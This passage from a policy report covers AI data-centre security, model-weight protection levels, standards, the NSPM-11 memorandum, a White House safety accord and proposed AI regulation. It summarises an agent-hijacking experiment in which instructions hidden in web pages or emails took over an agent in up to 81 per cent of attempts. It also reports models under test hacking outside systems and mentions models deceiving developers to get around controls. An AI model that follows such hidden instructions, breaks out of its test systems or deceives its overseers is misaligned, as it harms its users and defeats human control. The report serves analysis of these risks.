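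CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). Montgomery testified that the president's 2027 budget would cut the agency's funding by a further $707 million and reduce the money for working with infrastructure owners by 65 per cent. In September, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people while finishing the incident-reporting rule and setting up its new system for working with industry.

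Those recruits may include few data centre specialists, because CISA wants general infrastructure experts rather than advisers who focus on one sector (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Its strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). Generalists are a reasonable choice for a small agency that covers everything from water to elections, but they make a new sector harder to run well.

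A 17th sector might also take attention from the other 16. Data centres are competing with space systems and cloud computing for designation, and space companies and their allies have argued for a sector for years without getting one. Montgomery told the subcommittee that undersea cables need more attention too. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. Hayden expected a fight over which agency would lead on AI, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have played a large part in AI policy.

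Supporters can answer that CISA already spends time on data centres, so giving them their own sector might organise that work better. This is plausible if the new sector replaces parts of two existing ones, but less so if it is added to them and operators have to attend three sets of meetings.

Public help for data centres could also amount to a subsidy for some of the world's richest companies. The American Security Project estimates that data centres will need at least $2 billion of extra cyber and physical defences by 2030. Some analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027, according to Brookings. The $2 billion is 0.2 per cent of that, so the companies can afford to pay for the defences themselves.

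However, operators may not have enough reason to prevent outages. A five-hour outage in 2021 cost Amazon about $34 million in revenue, according to Lee, while the longer one in October 2025 may have cost the world economy billions. The comparison is rough because these were different events, but most of the loss from an outage probably falls on people other than the operator. An operator that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on prevention. This is a better argument for security duties, or for making operators pay more compensation, than for free government services. Free help is easiest to justify when only the government can provide it, as with secret intelligence about an attack being prepared.

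Priority access to equipment could be a larger subsidy to data centres than any of CISA's free services. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that delivery times for large power transformers have grown from under a year to more than four. If selected data centres went to the front of the queue, other buyers, such as the utilities that supply homes and hospitals, would wait longer.

### Frontier data centres built abroad

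In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings argues that the US government should decide which assets and which kinds of work can go to which countries, instead of allowing or forbidding foreign sites in general. It identifies four concerns:

- **Theft and sabotage.** A frontier data centre holds chips, software, training data and model weights in one place. A thief can carry an H100, though some larger AI processors are much harder to move.
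- **Jurisdiction.** The host government may have a legal right to demand data or change how the site operates.
- **Dependency.** Once companies have built expensive sites, the host can use them as leverage in a dispute with Washington.
- **Physical attack.** Reinforced buildings, jamming and air defence are costly and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

American designation would do little about any of these. CISA cannot direct emergency services in Abu Dhabi or overrule an Emirati court. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what protection the US government owes American-linked data centres abroad, or who is liable if a war interrupts their service. Customers who expect such sites to become targets might turn to Chinese suppliers.

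The kind of work matters because only some of it benefits from being near customers. A model responds faster to users in the Gulf if it runs there, but it can be trained almost anywhere. Developers consider training abroad mainly for electricity, quick permits and foreign investment. Keeping training at home would protect unfinished models and the research behind them, but finished models could still be stolen from data centres abroad, which need a copy of the weights to run them. A government worried mainly about theft would also have to decide which finished models could run abroad.

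Export licences offer more control over foreign sites than designation does. BIS has already attached customer checks and safeguards on remote access to some chip sales, and it could also require physical security, staff screening or American operation. An operator that wanted more American chips would have a strong reason to comply. Officials would still need a standard to write into the licence. The AI Action Plan called for a standard for high-security data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies, but the government had not produced it by June 2026.

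There is still little evidence on how likely each danger is. The Brookings paper, published in August 2026, mostly sets out questions, and Brookings plans to assess the threats and the options in further papers over nine months. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and any new policy would restrict the choice of sites for Google and other companies.

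## Safety and security standards

A standard is a written set of requirements or methods that many organisations can follow and that outsiders can use to judge them. For example, an export licence that requires a data centre to be "secure" has little effect until someone defines how secure it must be and how to check, which a standard can do. Committees of companies and national experts write most international standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST contributes to those standards and publishes its own guidance.

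Most standards start out voluntary and can then gain force in four ways:

- A large customer, often the government, buys only from suppliers that meet the standard.
- A law or a regulator accepts the standard as a way to show that a company has done its legal duty.
- An insurer charges less to companies that follow it, or a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company would do.
- Companies publicly promise to follow it.

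Insurance and liability have probably had the least influence on frontier models so far. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues that published best practices could help define "reasonable care", the standard that courts apply in negligence suits. Insurers are starting with AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. It combines an ordinary audit of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

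### Managing risk and testing models

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides an organisation's work on risk into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible, "map" means working out who will use a system and what could go wrong, "measure" means testing for those problems, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. The framework leaves each organisation to choose how much risk to accept, so even a reckless developer could follow it.

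ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers similar topics but is written so that an auditor can certify compliance. To be certified, a company needs an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, reviews by senior managers, and a procedure for correcting faults. The certificate applies to this management system and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

A standard for testing would have to specify the tasks, the tools and token limits, and the scoring method. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal AI policy has relied largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, so their quality matters even without a law. Testing methods are not yet settled. For example, one open-weight model got noticeably different scores on ExploitBench in two government reports published in the same month.

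AI agents are harder still to test because they act on what they read. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them. Researchers call this agent hijacking. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI and then CAISSI, published an experiment on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing public test succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Specialists then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Giving each attack 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent.

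An agent that a determined attacker could hijack four times out of five would have passed a standard based on the original test. In early 2026 the centre asked the public for evidence on securing agents and began an Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. Identity is a sensible place to start because a company can require every agent to carry its own credentials and limited permissions without first working out how to measure hijacking.

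### Five security levels for model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) gave governments and developers a common scale for protection against theft. Alstott, who had proposed in 2023 that developers guard their largest models, co-wrote it. Each security level (SL) corresponds to the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
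|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading cyber power in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top cyber power pursuing its highest priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

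RAND's security levels describe results rather than equipment. RAND suggested measures for each level, such as keeping weights on a few tightly controlled systems and giving fewer people access. But completing a checklist does not prove that a developer has reached SL4, because an attacker may find a route the checklist missed.

One of the more useful defences against theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the system that holds them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would increase that to 23 days, which gives security staff a good chance of noticing.

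A strict limit on outgoing traffic is impractical for a cluster that serves customers. A cluster that sends 10,000 replies a second, each about 2 kilobytes long, needs at least 20 megabytes per second of outgoing traffic. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the weights in 28 hours. A model still in training has no customers, so its limit could be much lower. CSET says it is hard to protect a model while large numbers of untrusted people are using it. It adds that even developing the option of protecting some weights against states could take years.

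Most public evidence of which level developers have reached comes from their own statements. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve certain actions. It said these protections should stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers. They did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes aimed specifically at the company. This puts them roughly at SL3 without its hardest requirement, defence against insiders, and short of SL4.

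CSET wrote in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the most advanced American models. Together with Anthropic's statement, this suggests that the leading developers' security was then at about SL3 or below. Both statements are judgements rather than independent test results, and security may have improved since.

More recent evidence is indirect. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but a developer that doesn't control what its test systems send out may also struggle to stop someone from sending out the weights.

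### Existing security standards for AI data centres

The US government already has security standards that it could apply to AI data centres. In a 2025 submission to the White House, IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed adapting four of them for the most advanced sites:

- NIST SP 800-171 lists requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information.
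- CMMC Level 3 is the top tier of the Defense Department's certification scheme. It adds 24 requirements to the 110 in the version of SP 800-171 that the scheme uses, and government assessors check them.
- FedRAMP High is the strictest set of controls for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data.
- FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for the hardware and software that encrypt data.

IFP called these standards incomplete and poorly targeted against the most sophisticated attackers. For example, a certified encryption module can protect model weights on a disk, but an ordinary chip decrypts them to run the model. Recent Nvidia chips can keep data protected during computation across a rack of servers, but IFP said the technique was not yet robust enough for a full cluster. An attacker with physical access can also open a chip or pick up its electromagnetic emissions. SP 800-171 has another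 gap because it is meant to keep information confidential, and sabotage can stop a training run without revealing any information.

Classified data centres were not designed for the performance and scale that frontier AI needs, so AI operators cannot simply copy them. IFP therefore wanted the government to help operators directly with security design, staff screening, supply chains, test attacks and hardware research.

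IFP also proposed that, to get companies to accept the requirements, the government create "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Companies that agreed to stronger security would get faster permits and help obtaining scarce equipment. Five gigawatts would power about 4 million H100 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. IFP argued that developers are racing one another and that any company that spends enough to stop Chinese state hackers risks falling behind. This is plausible, because a stolen model harms the country as well as its owner. The incentives would offset some of the disadvantage, but they would not improve security at existing sites or at companies rich enough to build without help.

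### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest in connecting AI standards to law. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it meets its legal duties under the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. It asks their developers to:

- write a framework that defines levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and explains which levels the developer will accept;
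- assess at least four dangers, which are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation;
- use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator;
- send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards;
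- report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

To protect model weights, each developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state external attackers. This requirement is close to RAND's SL3, though the developer must also consider what its future models will be able to do. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

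The code is much more specific about procedure than about results. Developers have to set their own definition of unacceptable risk, so two of them could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. The AI Office can at least compare their reports and question the more lenient one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it has to demonstrate its compliance in another way.

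### NSPM-11 and government purchasing

In the United States, the government has more direct influence over what it buys. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI used by the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others with national security roles. They have to make sure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Under the memorandum's definitions:

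- a reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions;
- a robust system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use;
- people can shape the internal behaviour of a steerable system so that it pursues a given set of objectives;
- people can monitor a controllable system and correct it when necessary.

None of these definitions includes a number, so a contract would have to specify one. If it required a failure rate below one in 1,000 uses, a tester would need about 3,000 consecutive uses without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence, because 0.999^3,000 is just under 0.05. The result would hold only if the tests resembled real use, but robustness is partly about conditions that nobody planned for.

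The memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods and a strategy with baseline security practices for AI. It required a White House review before publication and allowed some testing methods to stay classified. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, a former NSA official, says that the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary tests, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing inside the security agencies and makes it a term of the contract. He adds that a standard's value depends on the means to verify it, so the agencies need their own testers, computing power and test range. The memorandum makes the range subject to funding from Congress.

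The most contentious requirement is that agencies ensure no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, including its work as a subcontractor. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

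This followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government has good reason to avoid a supplier that can switch off a system during a military operation. But the memorandum refers to a company's "capability", and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can always switch it off, whatever it has promised. To remove that capability, an agency would need to run its own copy, which would create another place from which someone could steal the weights.

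The approval rule may also slow repairs. A developer that finds a dangerous fault would have to wait for approval before making a substantial change, while its commercial customers got the fix at once. Agencies could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance on a fast procedure for urgent security updates.

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden policy and has more doubts about the memorandum's implementation than its text. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC has a point about enforcement, because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Officials and commanders are responsible for compliance, and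 outsiders would struggle to check how they use classified systems.

NSPM-11 offers companies that want help with security much of what IFP had asked for. By 3 October, the NSA and other agencies were to set up partnerships that could include threat intelligence, staff vetting, joint test attacks and protection for data centres. These partnerships come without the security commitments that IFP would have demanded in return, and because they are voluntary, the developers with the weakest security can stay out.

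### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House listed in December under SpaceX. The text takes up one page. Mascellino describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
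2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company corrects any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duty and leaves open whether a law should later require these measures. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

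The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies committed only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

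The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will apply, so the auditor may help to write them. Desai, whose company sells AI audits, warns that a firm that helped to design a company's controls is in a poor position to judge them. Desai also points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. A company could therefore keep the promise with either a thorough examination or a favourable report on a narrow set of questions.

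Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships, published methods, and outside review of their work. Auditing firms like Desai's would benefit from such rules, but financial auditors already follow similar ones for the same reasons. As an easy first step, auditors could state in their reports what they did not examine.

### Evidence on whether companies keep their promises

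Five of the six companies in the accord, all but xAI, had made similar promises before. They were among 16 companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. These included outside tests of their models and protection for unreleased weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies' public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent.

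The 16 companies averaged only 17 per cent for protection of weights. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. The study measured what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have had good security, and it might reasonably have chosen not to disclose its defences. But a pledge that no outsider can check gives the public little assurance, and a confidential audit with a published summary would reveal much less to thieves than a full description.

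The study supports the accord's use of outside auditors and suggests that their reports should be at least partly public. The board committee also addresses the risk that managers will ignore internal warnings. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the internal checks found the problem but managers did not act. A committee that heard directly from the checking team might have acted sooner, provided its members understood the warning and were willing to delay a product.

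CSET also proposes giving employees a secure way to tell a government body when their company is breaking its own commitments, with legal protection against retaliation. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and breaking a voluntary pledge is usually legal. Employee reports would provide a check that does not depend on the company's choice of auditor.

### Whether standards can come before better measurement

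The usual objection to AI standards is that scientists cannot yet measure what matters most. The hijacking experiment is good evidence for this, since the measured risk rose sevenfold when better attackers tried. IFP says there is no reliable way to detect a hidden backdoor in a model, so no standard could currently certify that a model has none. If officials chose a test too early, developers might train their models to pass it, and buyers might trust the result long after attackers had switched to other methods.

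Critics also fear that companies will produce documents without improving safety. The Defense Department has had this problem with SP 800-171. Even these simple security rules needed someone to check compliance, and setting up the checks took years. The department long let contractors declare their own compliance, and in 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently applying the requirements. The department then developed CMMC, which adds outside assessment for many contracts and began to appear in new ones in November 2025.

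Supporters reply that rules about security and procedure can come first, because an inspector can verify compliance without a theory of how AI models behave. An inspector can count the people who can copy the weights, test whether one person can do it alone, and measure how much data leaves the cluster. This argument is convincing for security up to about SL3, where the useful measures are well known. It is weaker for SL5, which still requires research, and for dangerous abilities, where following the procedure correctly can still lead to a bad decision.

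CSET adds that experts would learn from writing best practices. They might find that they can agree on which levels of risk are intolerable, or that no developer can yet make a model resist every attempt to get around its safeguards. Either finding would help lawmakers before they wrote a binding rule. CSET wants the Commerce Department's testing centre, which was called CAISI when CSET wrote, to lead this work on each part of a developer's safety framework: identifying risks, setting limits, testing, reducing risks, and deciding who is responsible. The centre's small budget would limit how much of this it could do.

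CSET expects measures like these to have minimal downside, which may be too optimistic about liability. Once a government body publishes a best practice, a company that follows it can tell a court that it took reasonable care, even if the practice was weak or out of date. Giving each practice an expiry date would reduce this risk. For example, a test of resistance to hijacking could lapse after six months unless the centre had repeated it with new attacks, while a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights could safely last for years.

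## Risk-based regulation

Standards bind only the companies that accept them, and the White House accord sets no penalty for a company that misses its deadlines. Regulation adds a legal duty and a penalty. Matheny asked the government in 2023 to consider a regulatory framework based on an evaluation of risks and benefits. Since then, lawmakers have proposed measures ranging from a duty to publish a safety plan to a ban on superintelligence.

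### Regulating uses and regulating models

Regulation by use applies stricter rules to more sensitive applications. The EU's AI Act does this for areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It treats a program that sorts job applications as high-risk even if the model is small, but places almost no requirements on a spam filter. Regulation by model applies stricter rules to models with more dangerous capabilities, however customers plan to use them. The AI Act does this too, in a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

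National security proposals mostly favour regulating models, because rules about use depend on users intending to obey them. A regulator can identify and fine a bank that misuses a credit-scoring model. Someone planning a cyberattack is already breaking the law, so another rule about use would hardly deter them. The developers of frontier models are few and easy to identify, and they can refuse dangerous requests or withhold a model. Regulators may also not know in advance which uses are dangerous, as Matheny told the House in June 2023.

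Regulating models has drawbacks too. A hospital's security team may want the same skill at finding software flaws as an extortion gang, and a rule that keeps it from the gang also denies it to the hospital. Model rules also fail to cover the harm that small models can do, such as imitating a relative's voice to steal money. Delangue's preference for regulating uses makes more sense for that kind of harm. The EU regulates both models and uses, but its AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

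### Designs in order of strength

The table runs from the design that leaves the developer most freedom to the one that leaves it least.

| Design | Closest law or bill | Who is covered | Main duty | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Publish a plan and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
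| Incident reporting | RAISE Act (New York) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for the largest | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, possibly $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Mandatory testing by the developer | AI Act (EU) | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
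| Mandatory testing by the government | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Give the Energy Department what it needs to test the model | At least $1 million a day | Not enacted |
| Outside audit | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (US) | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Hire a licensed auditor every six months | Up to $1 million a day | Draft, not enacted |
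| Approval before release | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Developers of advanced AI | Submit plans before development and get approval before deployment | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases | Not enacted |
| Prohibition | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Everyone | Do not build superintelligence or systems with listed warning traits | Up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" | Not enacted |

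The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that it has not passed lapse then, so their sponsors will have to start again.

**California.** *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), which became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It requires a large developer to have a plan that describes how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer chooses its own danger levels but must then follow the plan, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model.

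An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments weakened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and making assessments of internal models confidential. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, but it still allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules, and its authority is not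 limited to financial companies, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a cap of $1 million per violation.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. California requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A thief may need months to do any damage, so the report could come too late to warn anyone. The European code of practice calls for a report of such a theft within five days. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would not require actual harm either, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, unlike California's rules, it does not cover a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

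The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. Developers don't need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can run its own evaluations and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, a much stronger penalty than any American state has.

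**The Hawley and Blumenthal bill.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) that September. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could lawfully release a model the day after it did badly in testing.

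That gap seems deliberate, because the programme is meant to collect evidence for later rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. Collecting evidence first is sensible while tests are weak, but the public would bear the risk in the meantime. The bill had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

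Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It has six sponsors, three from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Much of the draft copies California's law, but it adds outside audits. The auditors would check whether a developer follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. California leaves the second judgment to the developer.

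The draft would have CAISI, as CAISSI was still called in June, license the auditors and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. This answers much of Desai's complaint that the White House accord doesn't define a qualified auditor. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This might persuade more firms to become auditors, but losing a licence would then be the main penalty for a careless audit.

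Illinois took a similar approach in SB 315, which requires audits but does not license auditors. As of June, the legislature had passed the bill but the governor had not yet signed it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

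*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's frontier models arguably fit that description. The bill also covers any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design a biological weapon.

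Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the list would outlaw models already in use. One listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can do. This reading of the text is persuasive, although the sponsors may not mind, since they want to stop frontier development. The objection is a bigger problem for Casar's newer idea, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Developers already use models in their research, so a narrow ban would have to specify how much of the work AI may do, and the September bill never defines recursive self-improvement.

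### One model under a publication duty and an approval duty

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In the company's own tests, the model breaks into well-protected networks about as reliably as the models that beat AISI's Zero Energy range. The company plans to publish the weights.

Under a publication duty like California's:

1. The company already has a safety plan on its website. It needs no permission to train the model.
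2. While it uses the model internally, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months.
3. It compares the test results with its plan. If the plan rules out publishing such a model, publication would break the law. If the plan sets a higher limit, publication is legal.
4. It publishes the weights and a summary of the risks on the same day.

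The company could also change its plan. California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the state doesn't have to approve the change. The duty would therefore stop the release only if the company had committed itself in advance and cared about the penalty or its reputation. Otherwise, defenders would learn about the model when attackers did.

Under an approval duty like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, leaving aside the bill's bans:

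1. The company submits a plan before development, and the department can object.
2. The department tests the finished model before the company can release it.
3. If the department finds the same ability to break into networks, it refuses approval. The company can keep working on the model but cannot publish the weights.

The approval duty would stop this release if the tests were good enough. It would not prevent an accident during internal testing, like the Hugging Face break-in. It also would not stop a thief from copying the weights, or a foreign developer from publishing a similar model. A customer might make an approved model more dangerous by training it further or giving it better tools.

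The two duties would differ less if the company kept the weights on its own computers. It could then withdraw the model if outsiders objected after reading the risk summary, or when the first attacks appeared.

### The arguments over licensing

Requiring approval before release is a form of licensing. Its supporters include Sanders, Casar and some employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, endorsed the September bill, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Anthropic also favors letting the government block high-risk models.

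President Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

Casar told reporters that letting companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is an exaggeration, since most software companies release products without outside approval. Aviation supports his argument better, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Alstott compared his proposed assessments to the FAA's reviews of rocket launches.

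Certification works in aviation largely because engineers know how to measure what matters, such as the load that breaks a wing. It can still fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator would depend on companies at least as much, because most of the expertise is in the private sector. But the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the United States after the second crash, while nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model after its release. The comparison is a reason to doubt AI tests, and a stronger reason to review open-weight models before release.

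**Capture by large firms.** The fixed costs of licensing are easier for large companies to bear. If an application cost $5 million, it would add 5 per cent to a $100 million training run but only 0.5 per cent to a $1 billion one. A regulator with half a dozen regular applicants might also hire from them, rely on their explanations and come to favour tests that suit their products. A high compute threshold protects most small developers from licensing costs, but it doesn't help prevent capture. That would take published criteria and enough money to hire independent experts.

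Requiring a review before release would delay new models. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, that length would grow by about 20 per cent during a 30-day review and about tenfold during a year-long one. Defenders would also wait longer for models that could help them repair software. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of a closed model released four months earlier. If that gap held, anyone could be able to download an equivalent of the model under review before an American review of more than four months ended. A deadline would help only if the regulator had enough staff to meet it.

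Even a weak test can keep some dangerous models off the market. Suppose developers submit 100 models and 10 are too dangerous to release. A test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones would stop 8 of the 10 and delay 9 of the other 90. Two dangerous models would go on sale with government approval, which might make customers less careful. Without the test, all 10 would go on sale. Whether the test is worth using depends on how much damage one dangerous model can do compared with the harm from delaying a safe one.

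Fines, lawsuits and recalls come after a release, when some harm can no longer be undone. They can work for a model that runs on the developer's computers. In July, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. But such an order would do little to stop thousands of people from running weights they had already downloaded.

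The case for licensing is strongest when a company publishes the weights of a model whose dangerous capabilities exceed a fixed level, and weaker when the company hosts the model and can release it gradually and withdraw it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

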